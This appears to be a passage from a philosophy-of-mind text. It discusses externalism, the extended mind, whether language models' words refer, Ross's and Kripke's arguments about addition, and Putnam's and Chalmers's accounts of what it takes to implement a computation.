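The doubles also behave alike. Each fills a glass when he is thirsty, and his neurons move his arm without help from the chemistry of distant lakes. Some physicalists have therefore looked for a kind of content that the two men share, which they call narrow content. Ordinary content, which depends on the surroundings, is wide. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function in the mathematical sense. It takes a thinker's surroundings as its input and gives a wide content as its output. For the concept that both men express with "water",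 it would include:

f(Earth) = H₂O

f(Twin Earth) = XYZ

Both men have the same f, so an identity theorist could say that having f is being in a certain kind of brain state. But a belief with only narrow content isn't about anything until we specify the surroundings, so it isn't yet true or false. One can reasonably doubt that narrow content is content at all. Fodor himself gave up narrow content in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), having decided that cases like Oscar's are too rare to matter to psychology.

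A physicalist can instead identify the belief with a wider physical state, made up of the brain state and its relations to the surroundings. Oscar's belief about water would then consist in his having a certain brain state with the right causal links to H₂O. The belief keeps its ordinary content and is still entirely physical, but it is harder to see how that content could affect behaviour. A vending machine accepts a perfect forgery of a 1-euro coin as readily as a real one, because the mechanism responds only to the coin's size, weight and metal, and not to whether it came from a mint. If being about water is like coming from a mint, the fact that Oscar's belief is about water does not help cause his arm to move.

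Defenders of wide content can reply that we usually want to explain more than the movement of an arm. We may want to know why Oscar, who has moved house several times, always ends up living near water. He did something different each time, but the cases share a relation to water. This is a good reason to use wide content in explanations, although whatever moves his arm on each occasion is still in his body.

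### Otto's notebook

Putnam and Burge could allow that all of Oscar's thinking happens in his brain and that his surroundings only help to determine what it is about. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that parts of the surroundings can be parts of the thinking. One of their examples was the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together and often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. A 90-degree turn takes about 300 milliseconds on the screen, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds to imagine. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to count only the imagined turn as part of thinking.

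Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and sets off too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers said the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. To avoid counting every telephone directory as part of its owner's mind, they pointed out that Otto uses the notebook constantly, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. They added, less confidently, that he had accepted each entry when he wrote it.

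Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that this confuses a cause of thinking with a part of it. They joke that a pencil must think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark replied that a single neuron doesn't think either. He claimed only that an object can be part of a larger system that thinks, because of what it does in that system and not because it is in contact with a thinker.

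The reply answers the charge of confusion, but it relies on the functionalist idea that a state is a belief because of its role. Whether Otto's notebook has the role of a memory depends on how finely we describe that role. Adams and Aizawa point out that people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, which is not true of notebooks. If the role includes such details, the notebook doesn't fill it. Clark can answer that this standard is chauvinistic in Block's sense, because it would also exclude intelligent aliens whose memories work differently from ours. Adams and Aizawa also argue that thoughts, unlike ink marks, do not depend on convention for their meaning.

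Suppose the woman adding 36 and 59 writes the carried 1 above the tens column instead of remembering it. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the mark could be part of her calculating, and a corpus that included her page would contain part of the process as well as its result. On Adams and Aizawa's view, the mark is only evidence of a process in her brain. The mark is equally useful for predicting her next digit whichever view is right.

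### Whether a language model's words refer

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways. It knows no English, but it learns the statistics of their messages, then cuts the cable and answers one castaway in the other's place. Its replies about coconuts seem to mean nothing to it, because it has only had contact with signals. A language model trained on text appears to be in a similar position.

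Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism to challenge this conclusion. They ask us to imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read one false sentence about the mathematician Peano, which credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved that. If Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano fits Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would say nothing about anyone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

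1. A speaker can refer to something without having experienced it, being able to recognise it or knowing much about it.
2. It can be enough to belong to a community whose use of the word traces back to that thing.
3. The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind.
4. So if a model belongs to the community, its words can refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that a model belongs to a speech community. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) appeals to this condition to argue that externalism alone does not establish that a model can refer. Mandelkern and Linzen respond that the intention must require very little, because small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities, but they leave open whether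 a model can have it. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language only through a screen. Most people would probably agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy has a human mind and presumably has intentions, so his case shows only that isolation from the world need not prevent reference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, set a stricter condition, which applies to a model's inner states. To represent something, a state must carry information about it, and selection or learning must have favoured the state for doing so. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they do, so it is an error if one fires when there is no edge. Without such a history, nothing would distinguish correct from incorrect firing.

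Coelho Mollo and Millière think models easily meet the condition about information. Text carries traces of the world its writers live in, and the link can be indirect, since most people also know of enriched uranium only at second hand. The condition about selection is harder to meet, because the prediction stage rewards the right token whether or not the sentence is true. Their main argument therefore concerns a later stage, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. If people prefer accurate answers, this favours inner states that track the facts. Jumbly Grindrod objected that such a marginal procedure could hardly make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied that a state's meaning does not depend on how impressive the outputs are, since even very simple organisms have inner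 states that represent things.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in limited domains. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network's internal activity encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they altered this activity for a square, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that ordinary text rarely follows such strict rules.

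History matters in both accounts. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random parameters happen to match those of a trained one exactly. It would give the same answers, but they hold that its states would represent nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree that its words don't refer, because it has no link to any community. The accounts differ over whether a word's history in a community is enough for a new member to refer with it, or whether the new member's own states must also have acquired the function of tracking what the word refers to. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest that an inherited link might not be enough without such functions.

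One could accept part of each account. The word "elm" on a printed page refers to elms, though nothing in the page itself represents them, and a model's word might refer in the same way. But a thought is an inner state with content, so the stricter condition matters more to whether a model shares our thoughts. The case is therefore weaker for a learner that only predicts human outputs, because Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument relies on a later stage that such a learner never goes through.

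### What text records of the surroundings

If externalism is true, the structure behind a person's outputs can be entirely physical and still lie partly outside her brain. Some of that outside structure may be easier to recover than anything about her neurons. The patient's belief is about arthritis partly because of how doctors use the word. Doctors write a great deal, so a learner could pick up that usage from textbooks, dictionaries and corrections without any information about the patient's brain. Lupyan and colleagues point out that few people, if any, could invent number words for themselves, and that people without such words struggle to represent exact quantities even in a society that counts. So the woman's ability to think about exactly 95 probably depends partly on number words, which any large corpus contains.

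Other facts that determine the content of thoughts leave no trace in text. In 1750, the books on Twin Earth would match the books on Earth word for word. If engineers trained two identical models on the two libraries in the same way, the models would end up with the same parameters. Each planet's writers would have been thinking about a particular liquid, but no one could tell which one from their books or from the models. Yet on Mandelkern and Linzen's account, the model trained on Earth's books might still use "water" to refer to H₂O, because its words came from people who did, even though it would not have discovered what they were referring to.

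This complicates grade 3, the recovery of a person's algorithm and representations. A learner has the same representation as the woman only if its inner state stands for the same thing as hers, and comparing the two algorithms cannot establish that. In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states might track features of the world that don't correspond to human concepts at all, because its training differs so much from human learning.

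Text is also a poor substitute for a person's own contact with things. Buckner says that pure language models lack, among other things, a single perceptual point of view and memories that last from one conversation to the next. When the patient thinks that *this* ache is worse than yesterday's, the doctors' usage helps determine only what "ache" means, while his own leg and his memory of the day before determine which aches he is comparing.

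## The view that thought is not wholly physical

René Descartes defended the classic form of dualism in 1641. He held that mind and body are two different things that act on each other. The body takes up space, while the mind takes up none and is what doubts, understands and wills. So for Descartes, the woman who adds 36 and 59 calculates with something that is not part of her brain. Most dualists today claim less. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers defended property dualism, the view that people are made only of physical stuff but that the physical facts do not determine all their properties, namely what their experiences feel like.

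Chalmers asks us to imagine a zombie, an exact physical copy of a person that feels nothing. If a zombie is possible, he argues, the physical facts alone do not determine whether anyone has experiences. Frank Jackson's knowledge argument (1982) is about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn a new fact, which suggests that some facts are not physical. Many physicalists, including Papineau, grant that zombies are conceivable and that Mary lacked a concept, but deny that this shows anything non-physical exists.

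Both arguments are about experience. The woman's zombie copy would also write 5, carry the 1 and explain why the answer is 95, and Mary could do all her science before she ever saw red. Someone could therefore accept both arguments and still hold that reasoning is a physical process in the brain.

The older tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas put the division elsewhere. As Feser (2013) explains in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, they regarded sensations and mental images as bodily, and thought that only the grasp of concepts went beyond the body. Feser illustrates the difference with an example from Descartes. Hardly anyone can picture a figure with 1,000 sides precisely enough to tell it from one with 1,002, but we can easily think about one without thinking about the other.

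### Ross's argument

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, built an argument on this contrast, using ideas from modern analytic philosophy. In outline:

1. Some thinking, such as adding, has one definite form, which excludes every form that conflicts with it.
2. No physical process has a definite form in this sense.
3. So some thinking is not wholly physical.

Ross held that adding means doing something that would give the sum in every case. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. She may run out of time with long numbers or make a slip, but Ross took these to be limits of the person, not of what she is doing. He argued similarly about modus ponens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", which is valid because its form always preserves truth. If someone's inference were equally a case of another form, which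 fails to preserve truth when the sentences are very long, it would have no better claim to be valid than invalid.

For his second premise Ross relied mainly on Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagined a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that she has always used "plus" for a different function, quus:

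x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit plus, so they cannot show that he is wrong.

The woman with the pencil has already done a sum for which these two functions give different answers: 36 quus 59 is 5, and she wrote 95. But the sceptic can raise the limit, so that quus gives the sum whenever both numbers have fewer than a trillion digits, and 5 otherwise. At one digit a second, she would need more than 30,000 years to write down a trillion digits, so everything she writes will fit both functions.

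She might object that she adds column by column and knows what to write for every pair of digits, with or without a carried 1. There are only 200 such cases, and she may well have met them all. But her method also includes the instruction to keep moving left until there are no more digits. The sceptic can say that she has always understood this to mean "until there are no more digits, unless you reach the trillionth column, in which case rub everything out and write 5". If she replies that she has often told herself "I mean plus", the sceptic can raise the same doubt about what she meant by "plus".

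The same problem arises for machines. For any calculator, we can define a version of quus that differs from addition only for numbers it will never reach before it wears out. One might object that if the calculator did print 5 for a very long sum, it would be malfunctioning. Kripke's answer was that this would be a malfunction only if the calculator's program was for addition, which is the point at issue. We could ask the designer, but then it is the designer's thoughts that make it an adding machine. (The same doubt arises about its parts, since one circuit can count as different logic gates depending on how we label its voltages.)

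Ross also used this to argue against functionalism. A functionalist will say that addition is an abstract relation that links the states of both a mechanical adding machine and an electronic calculator. But quus links those states too, and nothing physical about the machines rules it out.

### Why Ross says that machines only simulate adding

Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about whether anyone means plus or quus. Ross rejected this conclusion. He argued that an act of adding must have the form of adding and no conflicting form, so if nothing about a machine makes what it does adding rather than quadding, it is doing neither. Since people do add, he concluded, they are not merely physical.

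Ross held that a calculator simulates addition very reliably, and that we call this "adding" because it gets the results we get by adding. "The machine adds the way puppets walk," he wrote. He also compared it to a flight simulator, in which pilots can learn to fly without leaving the ground.

The step from "there is no fact about which function it computes" to "it computes neither" needs more support. There is no fact about exactly where a hill ends, but it doesn't follow that there is no hill. Ross would say that hills can be vague but functions can't. He is right about functions, but the activities we describe as computing them may be vague. Ross himself observed that a rectangular door only approximates a Euclidean rectangle. Yet a carpenter who calls the door rectangular isn't mistaken, and someone might say the same of an engineer who says that a calculator adds.

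### Whether people really add

A physicalist could accept Ross's view of machines and extend it to people, saying that we too only approximate adding. Ross thought this would require us to give up far too much, and Feser gives four reasons. It is very implausible that nobody has ever added two numbers. It would be hard to explain how mathematics and logic, on which the natural sciences depend, could exist. If nobody ever reasons in a valid form, then the reasoning that led to this conclusion wasn't valid either. Finally, to deny that we add, we need a definite idea of what adding is, and having that idea is itself the kind of thought we are denying.

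The philosopher Peter Dillard replied that whether one sentence of a formal language follows from others has nothing to do with how people think. *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (Feser, 2017) answered that there may well be facts about which inferences are valid, but that if thought were physical, there would be no fact about whether anybody's thinking ever followed a valid form. This seems a fair answer. But a physicalist can respond that Feser's argument assumes what is in dispute, as Churchland did to the charge that eliminative materialism refutes itself. The argument assumes that a definite idea of adding must exclude every rival function a philosopher could define. Perhaps it need only exclude the ones that could make a difference to what we do.

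The last of the four points also moves from what we think *about* to the form of our thinking. Robert Pasnau accused Aquinas, though not Ross, of a similar slip. A thought about a red car isn't red, and a thought about an exact function may not be exact. Feser replies that when we reason by modus ponens, our reasoning has that form, and we aren't just thinking about it. This is a good answer for modus ponens, but it is less convincing for someone who merely defines addition in order to deny that anyone performs it, because she is only thinking about the function.

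Kripke thought we could manage without the facts that his sceptic denies. In a solution he attributed to Wittgenstein, we may say that the woman means plus as long as she uses the word as her community does. Dillard, drawing on an idea of Quine's, similarly proposed that we can take people to mean what we mean if our remarks do not puzzle them. Feser objects that hardly anyone is puzzled by the invalid argument "If it is raining, the streets are wet. The streets are wet. So it is raining", while most beginners are puzzled by the valid argument "If the sky is green, water is flammable. The sky is green. So water is flammable". He adds that nods and frowns need interpreting just as words do.

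These examples show that we can't define validity by people's first reactions. Kripke's proposal can handle them better, because a community includes logic teachers who correct beginners. But the community is finite too, so there are numbers that none of its members will ever add. For those numbers, the community's practice does not distinguish plus from quus either.

The physicist Robert Oerter accused Ross of inconsistency. He imagined a woman named Hilda adding two numbers and argued that everything Ross says about a calculator is also true of her, so Ross should conclude that she doesn't add. Feser answered that this follows only if Hilda is purely physical, which is what the argument is about. Ross assumes that Hilda does formal thinking and infers that she is not purely physical.

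Feser is right about the logic, but Oerter's example shows how much depends on the assumption that people's thinking has a definite form. Hilda's answers are no better evidence for a definite form than a calculator's are. Ross can point to her certainty that she is adding, but a programmer could make a calculator print the same assurance. To treat her certainty as better evidence than the printout, Ross has to rely on what each of us supposedly knows from our own case.

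### Whether a physical process can settle on addition

A physicalist who agrees that people really add has to reject Ross's second premise. Dillard tried to do so with an example from biology. In mitosis, each new nucleus gets a copy of the cell's chromosomes. Dillard defined "schmitosis" as a process identical to mitosis for some enormous number of divisions, after which it produces entirely different chromosomes. Every cell division so far fits both descriptions. We still think that cells in fact undergo mitosis rather than schmitosis, and we don't conclude that cell division is immaterial.

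Feser replies that the cases are not alike, because mitosis has no meaning. But Ross's premise was about all physical processes. He said that even a falling body fits functions that conflict with the law of falling bodies as well as it fits the law. He did accept that nature contains definite structures, such as benzene rings, because we can't describe these without mentioning a kind of matter, whereas a pure function like addition could apply to anything. Mitosis presumably belongs with the benzene rings. If so, Dillard's example doesn't refute Ross, but it shows that physical things can have a definite nature that goes beyond everything they actually do.

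#### Dispositions

Physicalists commonly reply that a system's nature includes what it *would* do. The woman will never add numbers with a trillion digits, but perhaps she would give their sum if asked. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, calls the main difficulty with this reply the "problem of finitude". People have no dispositions to answer questions about numbers too long for them to compute with. Asked to add such numbers, the woman would lose her place or die before she finished.

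We can try to idealise by asking what she would do with unlimited time, paper and memory, but Kripke objected that nobody knows what a person so different from any actual one would do. Stipulating that she would go on doing what she had always meant to do assumes that she already meant something definite. She is also disposed to forget a carry now and then, and we can't call this an error without first deciding which function she is computing.

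Fodor replied in 1990 that physicists accept the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would happen if molecules had no size. Simon Blackburn had suggested in 1984 that we do not need dispositions about very long sums, because it is enough that a person could repeat the short steps she is already disposed to take. Column addition fits this suggestion, since what the woman writes in a column depends on two digits and on whether she has carried a 1. As far as we know, nothing in her keeps count of the columns, and she would need something that did to compute the version of quus with the trillion-digit limit. The absence of such a counter is a physical fact about her that favours addition.

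Ross could say that she might be a quadder who lacks the counter she would need to quad properly. The missing counter can't refute him if the question is what she *ought* to write, because a faulty quadding machine looks just like an adding machine working normally. But if the question is how she actually works, she repeats the same step in every column, and nothing in her makes it true that she does something else after the trillionth.

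#### Biological function and the surroundings

Some physicalists think history can explain the "ought". Ruth Millikan argued in 1990 that the rule a creature follows is the one that explains how following it helped the creature's ancestors. Male hoverflies, for example, chase females by turning through an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across their eyes. We could invent a rule with an exception for movements that no male has encountered. That rule would fit the species' whole history, but the exception would not have contributed to any male's success.

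Feser objects to accounts of this kind with Putnam's example of a dog. Suppose that dogs evolved a brain state because it helped them to get meat. A dog would be just as satisfied and well fed with a vegetable protein that looked, smelt and tasted exactly the same. So we could equally say that the state evolved because it signals something edible with that smell and taste, and nothing in the dog's history makes the state stand for meat in particular. *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content* similarly concludes that theories based on causes and those based on biological functions both have serious difficulty explaining why a mental state has one definite content.

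Putnam's example makes it doubtful that a dog has a precise concept of meat, but it does not show that natural selection can never favour a simple rule over one with an exception that never matters. Still, suppose quadding differs from adding only for numbers more than a trillion digits long. Nobody's ancestors did better by adding than they would have by quadding, and neither did pupils who learn arithmetic at school. Millikan's account therefore distinguishes adding from quadding only if a good explanation leaves out exceptions that never mattered.

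Brian Leftow suggested that the brain and its surroundings might together settle what the brain alone does not, as externalists believe. Feser answers that we can treat a person and her whole environment as one big machine, and the question of which function it computes comes up again. He also borrows an example from John Haldane. Every figure with three angles has three straight sides, and vice versa, so no figure could cause us to think of one property without the other being present. But being three-angled and being three-sided are different ideas, and it takes some geometry to prove that they always go together.

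#### The naturalness of addition

Lewis answered in a 1983 paper that some properties and functions are objectively more natural than others. On his view, if two interpretations fit a person equally well, the correct one assigns her the more natural function. Adding is more natural than quadding because it goes on as before, without a sudden change. Dennett's preference for short descriptions also favors adding, because a definition of quus needs an extra clause.

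A sceptic may object that the clause is extra only in our language, since people who grew up with "quus" would need an extra clause to define "plus". Lewis held that naturalness doesn't depend on anyone's language. In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers finds the general idea that words tend to refer to especially natural properties interesting. But he sees little reason to believe the extreme versions, on which the world fixes what we refer to largely independently of how our minds work.

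Naturalness and the missing counter together make a good case that a physical system can add. The woman's lack of a counter is a fact about how she works, and naturalness gives a reason to describe her by what she does in every column. Ross thinks that addition is the only form her act has, so he would probably object that the better of two interpretations is still an interpretation. He would then have to explain how an immaterial act can have a form so definite that it allows no other interpretation.

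### Acts of thought that need no interpretation

Kripke considered whether meaning plus is a basic mental state, distinct from sensations, images and dispositions. He called this idea "desperate". The state would have to exist in a finite mind, and he could not see how any finite state could rule out a quus-like interpretation.

Feser thinks this objection assumes that the state is distinct from its meaning. Ink marks, sounds and mental images have features besides what they mean, so we can always ask what they stand for. We explain one such sign using others, as in a dictionary. If every sign were like this, the explanations would never end. Following a scholastic tradition, Feser concludes that some signs must be nothing but their meaning, and that concepts are such signs. On this view, we can't ask what else the concept of addition might have meant.

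The argument about endless explanations is a good reason to think that understanding doesn't always involve interpreting a further sign. Wittgenstein agreed, but he thought we show this understanding in what we do when we follow a rule, and he did not infer that anything immaterial was involved. Feser also doesn't explain how a single act, lasting perhaps a second, can settle the answer to infinitely many sums. He replies that a mystery is better than a contradiction. That is reasonable if every physicalist answer leads to a contradiction, but he has not shown this for the answers based on dispositions and naturalness.

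George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson propose that conscious experience makes our thoughts definite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines phenomenal intentionality as aboutness that conscious experience constitutes. Horgan and Tienson hold that human mental life contains a great deal of it. In one of their examples, a listener hears "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as a remark about guests and then as a remark about going to see one's family. The words may sound the same both times, but the experience is different, and they conclude that understanding has a feel of its own in addition to any sounds or images. They and Graham also say that thinking of a rabbit is a different experience from thinking of undetached rabbit parts, which would answer Quine's argument that nothing settles which of the two a person means.

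As Pautz presents the argument, there are facts about what we believe, the physical facts don't fix them, and only the conscious feel of thinking is left to do so. He objects that its proponents have not ruled out all the physicalist answers to Quine and Kripke, and that they neglect the possibility that ordinary sensory experience, together with facts about how our mental states function, is enough. He adds that they say very little about how the feel of a thought could determine its content. Galen Strawson, who holds a similar view, raised that question and answered, "It just can." Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that the feel of experience determines the content of any mental state other than a perceptual one.

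The proposal is particularly hard to believe about addition. The feel of thinking that 2 plus 2 is 4 would have to differ from the feel of thinking that 2 quus 2 is 4, even if the two functions agree on all numbers of fewer than a trillion digits. Few people would claim to notice this. Defenders can say that a conscious thought has its content built in, unlike a vague low mood that is about nothing in particular. But this is nearly the same as Feser's claim that a concept is nothing except its meaning, and it leaves the same question unanswered. (Feser himself doesn't appeal to experience, since mental images have a feel and are still open to interpretation.)

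Someone who believes in phenomenal intentionality need not be a dualist. If experiences are physical, so is whatever they determine. But Graham, Horgan and Tienson deny that physical facts determine the content of thought, and they acknowledge that this may amount to dualism.

### Learning from a mind that is partly immaterial

Suppose first that the non-physical part of the mind has no physical effects. Then everything that produces a person's outputs is physical. The woman and her zombie copy would write identical pages, so her page could contain no trace of anything non-physical in her. A learner that trains on her writing faces the same task as it would if physicalism were true. The learner may have no experiences, but this won't make its predictions worse. If Graham, Horgan and Tienson are right about content, however, a learner without experience could go through every step that led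 to her answer without thinking that 36 plus 59 is 95.

If the non-physical part does have effects, as Descartes believed, then causal closure is false and part of the cause of what people write lies outside their brains. A complete description of the woman's neurons would leave some of her movements unexplained, so a learner that captured the whole physical mechanism (grade 4) would still miss part of what produced her sums. The learner might still learn the regularities, since a body with a soul could also satisfy one of Putnam's machine tables. If a soul carries the 1 but sometimes forgets to, the answers will show this pattern just as they would if a brain did the carrying. The learner would fail only if the soul's contribution followed no pattern that a computer could reproduce.

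Descartes argued in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to give a sensible reply to whatever someone said to it. Language models now give such replies, so people's ability to converse is no longer evidence that they have immaterial minds. This does not refute Ross's argument, because he never predicted that machines would give worse answers than people.

Ross was not a dualist of Descartes's kind. Feser (2017) explains that in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, a human being is a single substance whose thinking naturally requires sensation and imagination, and therefore a body. On this view, we normally grasp a thought through words or images, and we may lose the thought if these are damaged, much as we can't read a smudged sentence. That would explain why brain damage can destroy someone's ability to subtract.

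When Ross revised *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* as a chapter of his book *Thought and World* (2008), he added the claim that an effect is never more definite than its cause, as when a wavering hand draws a wavering line. On this principle, a brain state cannot be the complete cause of a definite thought, although a definite thought can cause a less definite brain state. The principle is doubtful, because a clumsy push on a light switch still leaves it either on or off. Ross might reply that he meant a different kind of definiteness, but then the wavering line doesn't illustrate it either.

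Ross compared a thought to a musical score and its physical effects to a performance. Someone who transcribes a complex orchestral work by ear could write several different scores that all fit the sounds. If people's outputs are related to their thoughts in this way, there is a definite structure behind the outputs, but the outputs don't identify it. Even a complete record of every sum anyone ever writes fits infinitely many functions besides addition. A learner whose inductive bias favours simple rules will still continue the record as addition would. It will have found the function that people had in mind, although on Ross's view it cannot have that function in mind itself.

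He drew the same conclusion about the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997. He wrote that only Kasparov was playing chess and that the machine was a chess simulator, however often it might win. On his view, a learner could likewise reach grade 2, matching the woman on every possible sum, without ever adding. Finding a state for "1 carried" inside the learner would not show that Ross was wrong, because he would regard that state as part of the simulation. His view therefore does not change what we should expect a learner to do or contain. If his only mistake was to think that a physical process must realise a function perfectly or not at all, then a learner with the right states adds in the same sense as a calculator does. Whether the woman adds in any stricter sense would remain open.

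## Whether physical facts settle which computation a brain performs

Functionalists need there to be a fact about which organisation a brain has, or at least which small family of organisations. Ross's argument against such facts relied on sums too long for anyone to attempt. Another argument uses only computations of a few steps and concludes that almost any object performs all of them. If so, the woman's brain has the organisation of someone who carries, that of someone who rounds up, and every other organisation too. A learner would have nothing definite to recover at grade 3. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, adds that functionalists would have to accept that one brain has infinitely many organisations, each amounting to a different mind.

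The dispute is about what it takes for a physical system to implement, or carry out, a computation. *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out a very simple account, which pairs the system's physical states with the states in a machine table. The system implements the table if, whenever one state leads to another in the table, the physical state paired with the first leads to a physical state paired with the second.

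### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam popularized functionalism but later turned against it. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states, like the vending machine, and one without inputs moves from state to state by itself. Putnam's example had two states, but his method works for any number. It can be illustrated with a traffic light that changes every minute, from green to amber to red and back to green, and a rock that lies on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07.

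1. During the seven minutes, the light goes through green, amber, red, green, amber, red, green.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because signals from its changing surroundings constantly affect it. Call the collection of exact states it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. No exact state belongs to two collections.
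3. Define three broader states of the rock. It is in G when it is in s₁, s₄ or s₇, in A when it is in s₂ or s₅, and in R when it is in s₃ or s₆.
4. The rock then goes through G, A, R, G, A, R, G. In those seven minutes, G always leads to A, A to R, and R to G.

On the simple account, the rock implements the traffic light's program. If we grouped the same seven collections differently, it would implement a different program. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, objects that a list of whole numbers would do as well as a rock, since the pairing only lists the steps of the computation. That description is fair, because we had to know the light's sequence before we could group the rock's states. But it doesn't explain what a genuine implementation has that the rock lacks.

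Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He said it was running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall would be running any program a brain runs. Searle gave no construction like Putnam's, and he accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His main objection was that physics describes mass and gravity but not 0s and 1s. He thought physical states count as symbols only because somebody treats them as symbols, so nobody could discover that a brain is a computer in the way people discovered that the heart is a pump.

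Putnam claimed that, for automata with inputs and outputs, anything with the right outward behaviour implements every automaton that behaves that way. He did not claim that a rock implements a vending machine, because a rock doesn't take coins or release chocolate. If this is true, there is no fact about whether a vending machine has two states or keeps a running total of its money, and functionalism reduces to behaviourism. For a learner, grade 3 would then add nothing to grade 2.

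### Chalmers's account of implementation

Lewis could object that G is an unnatural jumble of states, because he thought some properties were objectively more natural than others. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doubted that anyone could objectively distinguish natural states from unnatural ones. He argued instead that a system genuinely implements a computation only if it would also have behaved correctly in circumstances that did not occur.

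If someone had picked up the rock at 12:03 and warmed it in her hand, it might have entered a state outside all seven collections. A real traffic light would still have changed on time. Suppose the light also has a fourth state, flashing, which it never enters between 12:00 and 12:07. Its wiring ensures that it would go from flashing to red if it did. Putnam's method assigns no state of the rock to flashing, because it only matches the steps of a single run.

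Chalmers then improved Putnam's argument by showing that an object with a reliable clock and a dial can meet both requirements for any automaton without inputs. A dial here is any part that stays where it is set. The clock makes the sequence reliable, and other settings of the dial supply the states that did not come up. Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because they can only follow a fixed path, whereas a person would have acted differently if the world had been different.

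Adding inputs helps, because the object must now be set up to respond correctly even to inputs it never received. But an object can meet this requirement just by recording its past inputs. Suppose the two-state vending machine prints every coin on a paper roll that nothing in the machine ever reads. Each possible roll corresponds to one running total. Whatever coins people insert, the machine and its roll together enter a state that we can pair with the correct total, so by the definition so far they implement the running-total machine. Chalmers found results like this counterintuitive and concluded that the definition needed more structure.

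He therefore required the states to have parts. In his combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of components, and the table specifies how each component's next value depends on the others. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the components must behave correctly in every combination. Suppose the running total has a tens digit and a units digit. At 19 euros, one more euro must change the units digit to 0 and the tens digit to 2. Two paper rolls, one for each digit, cannot fake this, because neither roll affects the other. We could combine a units roll that records 9 euros with a tens roll that records 13, which together stand for 19. After one more euro, the tens roll would record 14, so the tens digit would still be 1.

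Chalmers's account excludes the rock and the wall, and it allows the two vending machines to be organised differently even though they behave alike. It also makes sense of saying that the woman carries, which is partly a claim about what she would have written if she had carried nothing.

The account still has two weaknesses. In principle, one could build a fake in which every part records the state of all the parts at every step. A fake with three parts would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. No such object could exist for long, but Chalmers admitted his definition wrongly counts it as an implementation. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict. He pointed out that computers with virtual memory store the same item in different places at different times. The woman's brain might similarly hold the carried 1 and her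 place in the sum in overlapping groups of neurons. Chalmers left open how far one could relax the requirement without counting the fakes as implementations again.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop argued for a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited time every object open to its surroundings goes through the steps of any given run of an automaton. Chalmers can grant this, since he requires more than the steps of one run. They disagree over whether events that never happened can matter to a mind. Tim Maudlin had raised this problem about consciousness in 1989. It is hard to see how disconnecting an idle part of a system could change what the system experiences. The problem is less serious for thought. When we say that the woman is adding and not reciting a memorised answer, we partly mean that she would have written something else if the digits had been different.

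### One device with two truth tables

A system can meet Chalmers's conditions for several automata at once. The running-total machine, for example, is also a two-state machine if we record only whether the total is odd or even. This is harmless because the less detailed description follows from the more detailed one, but two equally detailed descriptions are more troublesome.

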